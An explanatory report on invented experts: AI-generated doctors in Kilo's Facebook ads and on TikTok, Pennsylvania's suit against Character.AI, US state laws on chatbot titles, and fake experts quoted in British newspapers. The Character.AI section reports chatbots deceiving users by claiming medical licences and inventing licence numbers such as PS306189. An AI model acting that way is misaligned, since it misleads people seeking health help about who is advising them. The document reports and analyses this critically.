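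Generated portraits have one clear advantage for the advertiser, because a newly generated face has no earlier uses for a reverse image search to find. A suspicious reader who searches for a stock photograph may find the same woman on another site as a lawyer or a dentist.

The network lost much of that advantage by giving one doctor, Hartman, 40 photos. The advertisers were probably testing which picture sold best and assuming nobody would compare them. The mismatched photos are stronger evidence that Hartman was invented than an empty search result would be, because a search may miss the right register. Meta could have found the problem without checking a register, by comparing the pictures in advertisements that named the same doctor.

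### How large the network was

The Kilo network ran advertisements featuring fake doctors, scientists and influencers through more than 90 Facebook pages. Seven pages linked to Kilo ran at least 135,669 advertisements between them, and the journalists analysed a little more than a fifth of these. About eight in ten of those they analysed led to websites that looked like health news outlets and often cited fake doctors.

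Meta showed the analysed advertisements 443 million times in the EU between June 2025 and June 2026. Meta chooses whom to show an advertisement and can show the same person dozens, so this does not mean that nearly all of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants saw one. The total for the whole network must be much higher. Meta publishes no comparable data for the United States or Canada, and former employees said that the United States was Kilo's main market.

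Kilo's revenue in 2025 was €404.3 million, up more than 70% from the year before. It spent €221.5 million on marketing, about 55% of its revenue. In its audited accounts, the company named "aggressive user acquisition strategies" as a key factor in its growth.

Indicator estimates that the advertisements in the sample cost $4.5 million to $7.5 million, or one to two cents each time Meta showed one. That total is only about 2% or 3% of Kilo's marketing budget for a year. The former marketing employee said that Kilo spent €1.5 million to €2.5 million a month advertising some single products on Facebook. The journalists therefore examined a small part of the spending, and their sample cannot establish whether the rest relied on invented doctors as much.

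The €404.3 million is the revenue of the whole group, including any sales made through other kinds of marketing, so it doesn't show how much revenue came from the fake doctors' advertising. The network also includes partners whose sales may not appear in Kilo's accounts.

### What Meta, Kilo and the authorities did

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, declined to comment on the record. He sent the journalists links to the company's content and advertising rules, and said that advertisers must follow them and the law.

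This is a weak answer, because nobody doubted Meta's rules and the complaint is that it did not enforce them. Meta also had more responsibility here than TikTok had for the Taylor-Robinson videos, because Kilo's network paid Meta to show its advertisements, while the TikTok videos were uploaded for free. If Meta had asked the advertisers for written confirmation from each doctor they quoted, they could not have honestly supplied it.

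The consequences for Kilo began in Lithuania. The state consumer protection office assessed what the journalists had published and said there might be signs of fraud, according to 15min's *Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo“: gali būti ir sukčiavimo požymių*. 15min's *„Kilo“ istorija* reported that the case had also drawn the attention of law enforcement, but neither this nor the office's statement is a finding against the company.

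Kilo's chair and largest shareholder is Tadas Burgaila, a businessman who appears as an investor on Lithuania's version of "Shark Tank". Venckūnas reports in *„Kilo grupės“ vadovas* that, after the investigation came out, the head of Kilo said Burgaila would look for ways to stop being a shareholder.

A regulator may not need to prove that any doctor was invented, because EU consumer law already bans fake customer reviews and false claims that a product can cure an illness. The medical claims for Pulsetto and InnerFlo are therefore a more obvious target than the diet advertisements, even though the invented doctors attracted most of the attention.

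### What it costs to invent a professional

Long before AI, a company with Kilo's budget could easily afford to invent a doctor, since it needed only a made-up name and a stock photograph costing a few dollars. Showing the ads to people costs much more. At the rate that Indicator's estimate implies, showing "Cardiologist Warns" 76,000 times would have cost roughly $800 to $1,300.

AI makes more difference to sellers who cannot afford to buy an audience. They depend on videos that platforms recommend for free, and those videos usually need a speaker. In a Guardian test of 5 December 2026, a reporter set up an online supplement shop and 12 personas in one working day for under £100, or at most about £8 per persona.

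A seller who spends £100 needs very few customers to recover it. Suppose the seller earns 10% commission on a €30 supplement, or €3 a sale. About 40 sales would then cover the £100. If the seller's only video got 19,000 views, one viewer in 475 would have to buy, and a seller with 12 personas can post many more videos. Buying 19,000 views at Kilo's rate would cost another $200 to $300, so free recommendations matter a good deal to a business this small.

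Some advertisers do both, paying for advertisements that feature AI-made doctors. *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment*, an October 2026 report by Summers for the fact-checking service of the Australian news agency AAP, describes dozens of Facebook advertisements for a gel pen that supposedly cures fungal nail infections. The advertisements used videos of AI-generated medical professionals and led to a website that falsely claimed thousands of five-star ratings on Trustpilot, a customer review site. As in Kilo's case, viewers saw an invented expert first and invented customers afterwards, but here the AI-generated experts could speak.

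The technology news site 404 Media describes a lawsuit between two American supplement companies, Humann and Ambrosia Brands. Humann alleges that Ambrosia, through a supplement company called Rosabella, directed and influenced the making of hundreds of videos and advertisements for TikTok's shopping service in which AI-generated "doctors" oversold the benefits of Rosabella's products.

These allegations come from Humann, a competitor with an interest in making them sound as bad as possible. But the case shows that someone can sue over an invented doctor even though there is no real doctor to bring the claim. A rival company that loses sales to false advertising has a motive to sue and usually the money for lawyers. When the product is an ebook that nobody else sells, no rival has that motive.

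### How many there are

beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed* quotes a New York Times summary of the newspaper's own investigation, which found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans. Many of the advertisements seemed to target older women.

The most detailed count comes from *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation that was also one of Indicator's partners. It identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish that used AI-generated content to give supposed health advice. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers, and 84 of them (36.2%) had published videos of AI characters posing as doctors.

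The 81.5 million followers are the total for all 232 accounts, of which only 37 posed as doctors themselves. These used names such as "Dr Rafael Vega" and "Mr Doctor", with avatars in white coats or consulting rooms. One was named "Dra Barbara", but its profile picture showed the name "Dr K. Smith". Many of the other accounts posed as grandparents or healers.

The mixture suggests that a medical professional is only one of several identities that work. An operator can make a new character for a few pounds, so they can post both a physician and a grandmother talking about turmeric and keep the one that gets more views. Simmonds and colleagues suggested that some people value the experience of patients and carers, and a grandmother may also appeal to them.

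All 29 of the Spanish-language accounts that posed as doctors had published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% had published unsupported claims about cancer. "Dr Alejandro Gómez" told viewers that four fruits starve cancer cells, in a video with more than 19,000 views. Google's Gemini detected in the video an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to what they generate. A watermark is much firmer evidence of AI generation than stiff movements or odd shadows, but this check works only on videos made with tools that add one.

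The Gómez video offered an ebook to viewers who commented "NATURAL", and many did. One person wrote, "Thank you for your advice, doctor." Each comment also helps the video spread. Many of the accounts sent people to other websites to buy books and supplements, including a €29.59 supplement on Amazon.

Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) reports 18 such accounts on TikTok, found in a few hours by searching for "doctor advice" and then following the platform's suggestions of similar accounts. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and one had two videos with more than 14 million views. The accounts generally did not label the videos as AI-generated, though TikTok requires it.

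The 18 accounts include both cloned and invented doctors. Some videos copied the surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, who host a podcast called "Talking With Docs", and others showed a man in scrubs whom Science Feedback did not identify. The accounts were found by searching for examples, which shows how easily an ordinary user can come across them but does not give an estimate of the total. TikTok's suggestions will then lead that user to more of them.

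Most of the TikTok accounts were not openly selling anything, which Science Feedback thinks may be because they were building an audience first. TikTok pays some creators for popular videos longer than a minute if they have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Several of the accounts had many times more followers than required, and their operators could also sell the accounts. Operators who make money in these ways use the doctor to get attention, much as "Usa Soldier Life" uses weeping soldiers, and it matters little to them whether anyone follows the advice.

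After Science Feedback sent TikTok the list, the company said it had removed the accounts that broke its rule against impersonation. It also cited its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2025, according to which 99.3% of the violating content it removed was taken down before anyone reported it. That percentage covers only content that TikTok removed, so fake doctors it never noticed do not lower it.

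The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* reports a much larger estimate from the British digital marketing agency Hallam, which analysed 1,198 TikTok videos. Hallam found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos and in 84% of the videos returned by searches for "health tips". The most popular AI-generated videos averaged 2.5 million views.

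These percentages are weaker evidence than the fact-checkers' counts, mainly because "AI-generated content" is a much broader category than AI-generated doctors. A video with a real nurse and an AI-made background might count. TikTok objected that the percentages came "from a marketing agency with commercial interests". Agencies do often publish striking research to get publicity, but TikTok has a commercial interest too, and it could settle the matter by publishing its own figure.

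The 84% also comes from a single search phrase, and someone searching for "asthma inhaler" might see very different results. The Next Web mentions a separate study in which nearly 60% of the videos TikTok showed new users were low-quality AI content. If both figures are roughly right, popular health videos are no more likely to be AI-made than other videos shown to new users, although the two studies may have defined AI content differently.

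### What the counts leave out

The follower totals, like those for the false veterans' pages, count some people more than once. The overlap is probably large, because the accounts resemble one another and platforms recommend similar accounts to the same people. Maldita.es (2026) also found signs of coordination in a network of AI-generated health characters on Instagram. "Paulina Secretos Salud" followed "Mother Juba", who followed "Shaman Glenroy", who followed "Miriam Beiler". The Beiler account presents her as a "Doctor of Traditional American Medicine" and sells yerba mate energy drinks. Twelve of the accounts had the word "wellness" in their usernames.

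The 232 accounts may therefore have far fewer operators. But similar names and videos are weak evidence of a single owner because, as Indicator has pointed out, people who run such accounts often copy one another's scripts and even whole videos. The difference matters to platforms because banning one operator who runs 50 accounts would remove them all, while 50 imitators would require 50 separate decisions.

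Some of the followers may never have chosen to follow a doctor. Operators buy and sell accounts that already have an audience, so a page that now gives advice about diabetes may have gained its followers by posting about recipes or football. Operators can also buy fake followers and views. Kilo's 443 million views came from paid advertising, and the figure includes every time somebody scrolled past without reading.

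Nobody has measured how many sales the invented doctors caused. Kilo's growth is weak evidence that they helped, since a company that spends €221.5 million a year on marketing has every reason to drop an approach that doesn't sell. But the advertisements also offered easy weight loss, which sells without a doctor. The doctors may also have seemed credible without increasing sales. In Alsan and Eichmeyer's experiment, a white coat made speakers seem far more expert but did not make viewers more willing to get vaccinated.

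The advertisers and Meta could fairly easily measure how much an invented title adds to sales. Advertisers routinely show two versions of an advertisement to randomly chosen users and compare sales. Testing an advertisement that quoted "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman" against an otherwise identical one without her would measure the effect directly, which academic experiments have not yet done. The network used at least 40 photos of Hartman, so somebody in it may well have run such comparisons.

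Harm to health is harder to measure, because people who delay treatment after watching a video seldom report it to anyone who records such cases. Frankie Swords, NHS England's national medical director, said that many clinicians report seeing more patients who are worried and confused by false advice. That statement covers false health advice from any source, not only invented doctors.

Some individual accounts describe worse harm. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Deepfake‑Ärzte verkaufen erfundene Medikamente*, summarises reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC on people who lost money to advertisements for made-up medicines, some of whom stopped taking real treatment. Those advertisements used clones of real doctors, so some victims may have trusted a person they had already heard of. An invented doctor has no such reputation and may do less damage per viewer.

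## A chatbot that claimed a medical licence: Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

A chatbot playing a doctor responds to each user's symptoms, whereas an invented doctor in an advertisement delivers a fixed message. If a user asks for a licence number, the chatbot may make one up. In May 2026 Pennsylvania went to court over a character that did this.

The defendant is Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, a site and app where people chat with characters other users have created. It has more than 20 million monthly users, and they have made over 18 million characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a department investigator opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, and he picked "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor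 of psychiatry. You are her patient."

The investigator wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor."

The chatbot then claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration with the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. When he asked whether it also had a licence in Pennsylvania, it said it did, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania licence number.

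By 17 April the character had had about 45,500 interactions with users. The number of people is probably much smaller, since one person can have many interactions, and it is unknown how many asked about a licence. The complaint does not identify anyone who believed the claim, and the investigator was only posing as a patient.

Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced the suit on 5 May, calling it the first of its kind by a US governor. According to White (2026), in *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, the suit came out of a task force of 12 state employees that had received 18 complaints about chatbots since February.

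### Why a language model makes up a licence number

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far. On a role-playing site, that text includes the character's description, so the model is in effect continuing a scene between a psychiatrist and a patient. In such a scene, a psychiatrist asked "Are you licensed here?" usually says yes. Licence numbers tend to be a few letters followed by some digits, so the model produces something in that format, whether or not the number exists.

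Kindroid, another company whose users chat with AI characters, gave White (2026) much the same explanation in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*. Its model produces plausible text to match the role, just as it would invent a patient's history, and cannot check the state's register.

That fairly explains how the false claim arises, but it is a poor excuse. The company knows that none of its characters has a licence, so the model can answer correctly without checking a register. Developers can also train or instruct a model not to claim one. White tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and those on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

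White's result with Replika is less worrying than some of the others. The chatbot at first declined to give medical advice, and offered a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who does that knows they made the doctor up. But "Dr. Jenna" on Talkie was already available to anyone, and had more than 37,000 "connectors". It suggested that the reporter's symptoms could come from depression, claimed five years in practice and gave its licence number as 12345.

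### The state's argument

Pennsylvania has no law on AI in health care, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The medical board is therefore relying on the state's Medical Practice Act, which was written with human impostors in mind. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Only a medical doctor may practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to practise it, whether by using a title such as "physician" or in any other way.
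2. Emilie's messages held it out as authorised, through the title of psychiatrist and the false licence number.
3. Character Technologies is responsible for those messages, because it allowed the character to talk to the public.
4. Character Technologies has no licence to practise medicine.

If a court accepts all of this, the Act requires the court to order the company to stop. The board is not asking for money, but it wants a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct while the case continues.

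The company can hardly dispute the wording of the Act or that it has no licence. Cooley (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that unlicensed practice appears easy to prove, since a platform can break the law without providing any care. The disagreement is over whether a fictional character's words count as holding out, and whether they count as the company's.

The Act is hard to apply to software. Its ban applies to a "person", and a court's order lasts "unless and until he has been duly licensed", which a chatbot could never be. The board gets around this by suing the company, and the Shapiro Administration reads the Act as covering any "individual or entity". But Character Technologies never called itself a psychiatrist, so the board has to treat a character's first-person claim as a claim by the company that runs it.

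The board also argues that using the title "psychiatrist" is enough by itself to break the law. That seems too broad, because a character in a hospital romance would then break it by introducing herself as a doctor. The board's case is much stronger on the licence number. Few stories need a psychiatrist with a valid licence in the reader's own state, and the investigator had just asked about treatment for himself.

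### Who is responsible for a character that a user made

A user created Emilie, according to the law firm Dechert. In *Your AI Therapist May Need a Lawyer* (2026), Alston & Bird asks how far a company must go to ensure that characters made by its users do not claim to be licensed professionals.

The answer may depend on which words the court looks at. The user presumably wrote the description, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The company's model wrote the replies, including the claimed stint in Philadelphia and the licence number. A landlord does not practise medicine when a tenant poses as a doctor, but an employer who writes the false doctor's lines is in a different position. Character Technologies falls between the two, since a user chose the role and the company's software wrote the dialogue.

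The same division matters for Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 federal law that gives American platforms immunity for their users' posts. In TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, Jordan Cohen, a health care lawyer not involved in the case, predicted that the company would rely on this immunity. He thought courts might hesitate to grant it, because companies fine-tune their models and write instructions that limit what the models can produce, so they do more than host somebody else's article.

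Section 230 therefore looks like a better defence for the character's description than for the chatbot's replies. The company could answer that the model only continued the role a user had given it, but the user did not write the licence number and may never have thought about Pennsylvania.

The company could be held responsible without having to inspect 18 million characters by hand, because it could stop all of them from claiming to hold a real licence, whoever created them. The results for general-purpose chatbots in White's test suggest that this is feasible.

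### Fiction and disclaimers

Character.AI has declined to comment on the lawsuit, so its position comes mostly from a public statement that Levy (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI*. The site displays disclaimers that characters are not real people, that everything they say "should be treated as fiction", and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice. Dechert adds the underlying legal argument that someone who has been told a conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

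Reliance matters less here than in a suit by a patient who took bad advice, because the Medical Practice Act does not require a victim. The disclaimers could still help the company by showing that the character never held itself out as a doctor. Viewers know that an actor who plays a surgeon on television is not claiming to be one.

However, a television surgeon does not ask viewers about their own symptoms. Emilie's answers contradicted the disclaimer on whether the user was talking to a licensed doctor, which a worried user would want to know. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she was not convinced that users take in the disclaimers. Commenters on some AI-made soldier videos also seemed to miss the labels. Cooley warns that disclaimers may even be used against a company as evidence that it knew the law.

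Most people who chose Emilie may well have wanted to role-play. Nobody has published figures on how many had real symptoms, but a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, found that about a third of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, according to TechTarget. At least some of them very likely ended up on a role-playing site.

### Free speech

Character.AI has already made a free speech argument in another case. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been chatting with its characters. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in *Character.ai responds to a wrongful death lawsuit aimed at its chatbots*, the company argued that holding it liable would violate the right of millions of users to receive protected speech.

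Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's claims proceed on 21 May 2025, according to *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, also from Garcia's side, adds that the judge questioned whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' output at all. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review the ruling, which does not bind Pennsylvania's courts.

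Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the Constitution may not protect all of it, the law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). In *Alvarez*, a case about a man who falsely claimed to have received the Medal of Honor, the Supreme Court left governments free to punish people who pose as federal officials. Falsely claiming a medical licence seems closer to posing as an official than to claiming a medal, because patients rely on the licence when they make decisions about their health. The company's best reply is that a character's lines in a story are not lies. A court could respect that distinction by banning claims to hold a real licence while still allowing fictional doctors.

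No ruling in the Pennsylvania case seems to have been published by early December 2026.

### Laws written for chatbots

The California Legislature passed a new law on the matter, *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025). The governor approved it on 11 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *AB 489 (Bonta) Chapter 615, Statutes of 2025*.

California already banned terms, letters and phrases that falsely imply a licence to practise a health profession. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bill applies those bans to anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality", and puts them under the same oversight and enforcement. In a case like Emilie's, "functionality" would cover what the chatbot tells a user as well as how the company markets it.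 Because the bill names developers and deployers, it also avoids most of the argument about whether the character's words count as the company's.

A lawyer for Character Technologies could argue that if California needed a new law to cover software, Pennsylvania's older Act may not cover it either. *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that existing law explicitly covered only individuals or corporations misrepresented as medical providers. But the Senate committee wrote that the bill "clarifies" the existing rules, which suggests that they may already have applied to AI. Legislatures often pass a law to settle a doubt without conceding that the old law fell short.

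A Medical Board of California (2025) briefing lists the California Nurses Association, the health care company Kaiser Permanente and the state's attorney general among the bill's supporters, and records no opposition.

Other states have chosen different targets. National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) describes several of the measures below.

| State | What the measure does | Status | Source |
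|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Bars any nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, from using professional nursing titles | In force since 1 January 2026 | National Law Review |
| Delaware | Bars nonhuman entities from titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse", from holding a licence and from practising medicine | Enacted in 2026 | Cooley |
| New York | Stops chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot; penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Passed the Senate on 26 May 2026, then went to the Assembly | Dechert |
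| Nebraska and Idaho | Require disclosure if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | In force from 1 July 2027 | National Law Review |

Oregon and Delaware go further than banning deception, because their wording would cover a chatbot that openly calls itself an "AI nurse". The New York bill would remove Character.AI's main defence.

By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Those laws cover the service rather than the title, so a chatbot could break them without claiming a licence. A private lawsuit in California makes a similar complaint, alleging that ChatGPT broke state law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*).

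Texas has opened an investigation into Character.AI for hosting chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to *Pennsylvania Is Suing Character.AI Over Chatbots That Pretend To Be Licensed Doctors*. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, but mainly over harm to children.

A federal rule could replace much of this. In March 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would forbid companies to imply that a chatbot holds a licence in health care, law, accounting and several other fields, and would let people sue over violations. But in December 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider onerous. Pennsylvania's suit is probably less exposed to such a challenge than Delaware's law, because it relies on the Medical Practice Act, which is not about AI.

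### Does an openly artificial nurse gain from the title?

Emilie claimed to be a human doctor, but a company could instead give a chatbot an occupational title and admit that it is software. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether the title would help. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan a month before collecting the data in July 2025.

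They randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to read health advice from one of three sources. One was "Nurse Dobson", a licensed human nurse replying through a patient portal. Another was an "AI nurse", described as a custom-trained AI that simulates a health professional using medical data. The third was ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

Each participant read three conversations between a fictional patient and the source, about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs to have children later. In the first two, some people read advice that matched common sense and others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

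| Rating, averaged over participants | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should take the advice (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The credibility and advice ratings come from the cholesterol and chest conversations. The human nurse scored highest on every measure, by about half a standard deviation on competence and benevolence. The "AI nurse" scored slightly below ChatGPT throughout, by margins small enough to be due to chance. Given the reported margins of error, any credibility the nurse label added over ChatGPT was probably less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

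Calling a chatbot a nurse may still make people trust it more. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's reputation may have made up for its lack of a medical label. A cleaner test would be to show everyone the same unknown chatbot and describe it as a nurse to only half of them.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the human nurse's licence from the effect of her being human, since she had both and the other sources had neither. If the licence accounts for much of her lead, a chatbot that claims one, and is believed, may gain trust. Landrum and colleagues did not test a chatbot that lied about what it was.

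The content of the advice affected its credibility nearly as much as whether it came from the human nurse or the "AI nurse". Advice that matched common sense averaged 3.46, and surprising advice averaged 3.12. The gap was wider for chest discomfort (0.48) than for cholesterol (0.20). A chatbot that agrees with its user may therefore be convincing without a professional title.

The label did seem to matter to people who were sceptical of medicine. The higher people scored on medical scepticism, which included agreeing that they understand their health better than most doctors do, the more competent they rated the "AI nurse". The correlation was 0.18, so scepticism accounted for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings, and there was no such pattern for ChatGPT. Sceptics also rated the human nurse as somewhat less benevolent. Landrum and colleagues suggest that an "AI nurse" offers such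 people medical knowledge without the medical establishment. They had not predicted this result, so somebody should repeat the test before a regulator or company relies on it.

The experiment probably overstates how much any label matters in ordinary use. Landrum and colleagues removed everyone who could not correctly name the source of the advice, so everyone left had noticed whether the source was a nurse or a chatbot. Someone scrolling past a disclaimer on Character.AI may not notice it.

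## Invented experts in newspapers and online debate

An invented professional can also work entirely in writing. For years British newspapers and magazines, including the Telegraph, The Sun and Vogue, quoted a London psychologist called Barbara Santini on subjects from friendship in old age to astral projection. *News Hoax*, a Guardian report (Savage, 2025), also lists vitamin D and the health benefits of playing darts among her subjects.

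In *Virtual reality*, an investigation for the journalism trade magazine Press Gazette, Waugh (2025) tried to find out who Santini was. She claimed a degree from Oxford, but her main online presence was on the website of Peaches and Screams, a sex toy shop. Her address was a serviced office, and Waugh could not find her on any British professional register of psychologists. She said by email that she could not take calls, and did not reply to a request for proof of her qualifications. When Press Gazette told the shop it was about to publish, "Barbara S" threatened on WhatsApp to sue for defamation, but Press Gazette never heard from her lawyers.

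Waugh's first article, in April 2025, did not claim that Santini was invented, but two months later, in *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025), he wrote that she did not exist. By then an anonymous former employee of the shop had told him that the staff knew some of the experts they quoted were fictional, including a doctor called Charlotte Cremers. The employee was less definite about Santini, saying that she was never available for calls or meetings and that there might be "something unusual about her".

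Waugh is probably right, since the shop seems to have invented other experts and nobody has shown that Santini is a real person. But most of the published evidence consists of things he could not find. Her absence from the registers proves little, because British law protects only narrower titles, such as "clinical psychologist", and anyone may use the title "psychologist".

### What is known about each expert

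Press Gazette has since named dozens of doubtful experts, though the strength of the evidence varies. The cases below come from the 2025 articles, *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), and Waugh's reports on James Allen (*Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, 2026) and Eleni Nicolaou (*Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, 2026).

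| Expert and claimed occupation | Established | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rebecca Leigh, biochemist and science educator | Academized, an essay-writing company, admitted that the name and photograph were false | Whether the writer behind the name knows any science |
| Charlotte Cremers, London GP | The news site Byline Times could not find her on the medical register; the former employee said staff knew she was fictional | Who wrote her quotes |
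| Barbara Santini, psychologist | She gave no proof of her identity or qualifications | Whether a real person stands behind the name |
| Jessie Chambers, travel writer | Global Work and Travel, her supposed employer, admitted that she was a byline for its staff | How much of her advice AI wrote |
| Jessica Leoni, relationships expert for a dating site | The site said that a real employee with 14 years' experience was behind the comments | Where newspapers got a photograph of a porn actress to illustrate them |
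| James Allen, finance expert | He failed the checks of Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts | Whether he exists |
| Eleni Nicolaou, art therapist | Qwoted removed her because her details were false | Whether she exists; Press Gazette's analysis suggests that AI made her photograph |

Press Gazette removed Leoni from its list of questionable experts after the dating site explained who she was. A wrong photograph had made a real source look invented, and a psychologist with no social media accounts could look invented too.

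Press Gazette often relies on Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. A high score is weak evidence that an expert does not exist, because real experts use chatbots too.

### How the quotes reached reporters

A reporter who needs a quote from a psychologist by the afternoon can post a request on a service such as ResponseSource or Qwoted. Publicity firms and companies reply with a short biography and a quote ready to paste into the article. In return, the reporter names the company and may link to its website.

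The sender usually wants the link. Google looks for signs of experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust when it ranks websites, so a link from a national newspaper can move a shop up the search results. This explains why "Rebecca Leigh" commented on avocados, employee benefits and music streaming. Published quotes probably also make later ones easier to get, because a reporter who looks up the name finds it in respectable publications.

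ResponseSource told Waugh that it checks whether its clients are legitimate organisations. Peaches and Screams was a real business, so it could pass that check and still put forward an invented doctor. Qwoted checked the expert, and closed Santini's account soon after it opened because it had doubts about her credentials and the login location.

AI mainly made it possible for invented experts to answer every request from journalists. Laura Purkess, consumer features editor at The Sun, described a publicist with no surname who often sent three or more finished comments on almost any subject within an hour. Rosie Taylor, a freelance journalist, received three nearly identical replies at once, all with the same headshot. Waugh (2026) reports in *Named* that Pressflow, another request service, rejected 25 of 37 people who signed up in one surge. One of those rejected was a nutritionist whose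 photograph, probably AI-generated, showed her behind what looked like a three-foot banana.

People could invent experts without AI. George Driscoll, a publicity manager at the financial app Remitly, used a request service to find comments on food trends. When he checked the WhatsApp photograph of a supposed female pastry chef who had sent him a good comment, he found a man who worked on search rankings for a recipe blog. But before AI, somebody had to write each plausible comment, which limited how many requests an impostor could answer. In Spence's terms, a newspaper quote used to be a costly signal, and it now takes much less effort to get.

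### What newspapers corrected, and what still gets through

Several publishers removed or amended articles that quoted Santini, but they were slower with those that quoted Cremers. Byline Times reported in 2023 that it could not find her on the medical register, which a reporter could have searched in a minute or two. Her quotes about why a person might turn blue and about the dangers of ear-plugs were still on the Sun and Express websites in April 2025.

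By January 2026 Press Gazette had listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had together appeared over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. One was "Fiona Jenkins", a gardener who appeared in British media 170 times in three years but had no online photograph of herself in a garden (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette Reality Wars investigation recognised by Paul Foot Awards*).

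Waugh and Ponsford then examined 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 each from The Sun, the Mirror, the Daily Mail, the Daily Express and the Daily Star. In 24 cases the expert did not exist, could not be traced or had no name. That rate of nearly one in ten does not apply to the British press as a whole, because Press Gazette chose titles that had already published such material. The 24 exclude real people speaking outside their field, such as a carpet company's online sales expert who gave advice on pest control. The Sun deleted five of the seven articles that Press Gazette questioned.

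Publishers have since tightened their checks. Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, has compiled a directory of trusted publicity agencies, and Yahoo News makes writers fill in a form with LinkedIn and website links for each new interviewee. But links are a weak check. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, a publishing director at the gambling marketing company Gentoo Media, told Waugh that people who work on search rankings now create LinkedIn pages for their invented experts, and that the best profiles are almost undetectable.

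Nicolaou's LinkedIn and Facebook profiles led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. She appeared in the media more than 30 times, and Forbes quoted her in May and July 2026, over a year after the Santini story. In an article on Psychology.org she described helping somebody to "finally feel their grief". If she does not exist, the patient was invented too, and that claim of experience is harder to check than a qualification. Qwoted had by then banned hundreds of agencies, executives and supposed experts.

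Taylor now takes comments by email only from people she knows and trusts, and phones everyone else. This takes her more time, but it would have stopped Santini, who did not take calls. Phoning does not catch everyone, however. The Telegraph withdrew an interview about school fees because the interviewee had deceived its reporter about his identity. Another request service, Sourcee, plans to make experts record their answers live on camera.

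In September 2026, Press Gazette launched a tool, Made by Humans, to help publishers avoid misleading AI-generated content (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). A tool that checks for AI-generated content would not flag an invented doctor whose quotes a person had written.

Nobody seems to have measured whether readers believed the invented experts. Most of the advice was harmless in itself, such as what colour to paint a nursery. The harm may be mostly to real psychologists and doctors, who lose space in the papers to people whose publicists respond faster.

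### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

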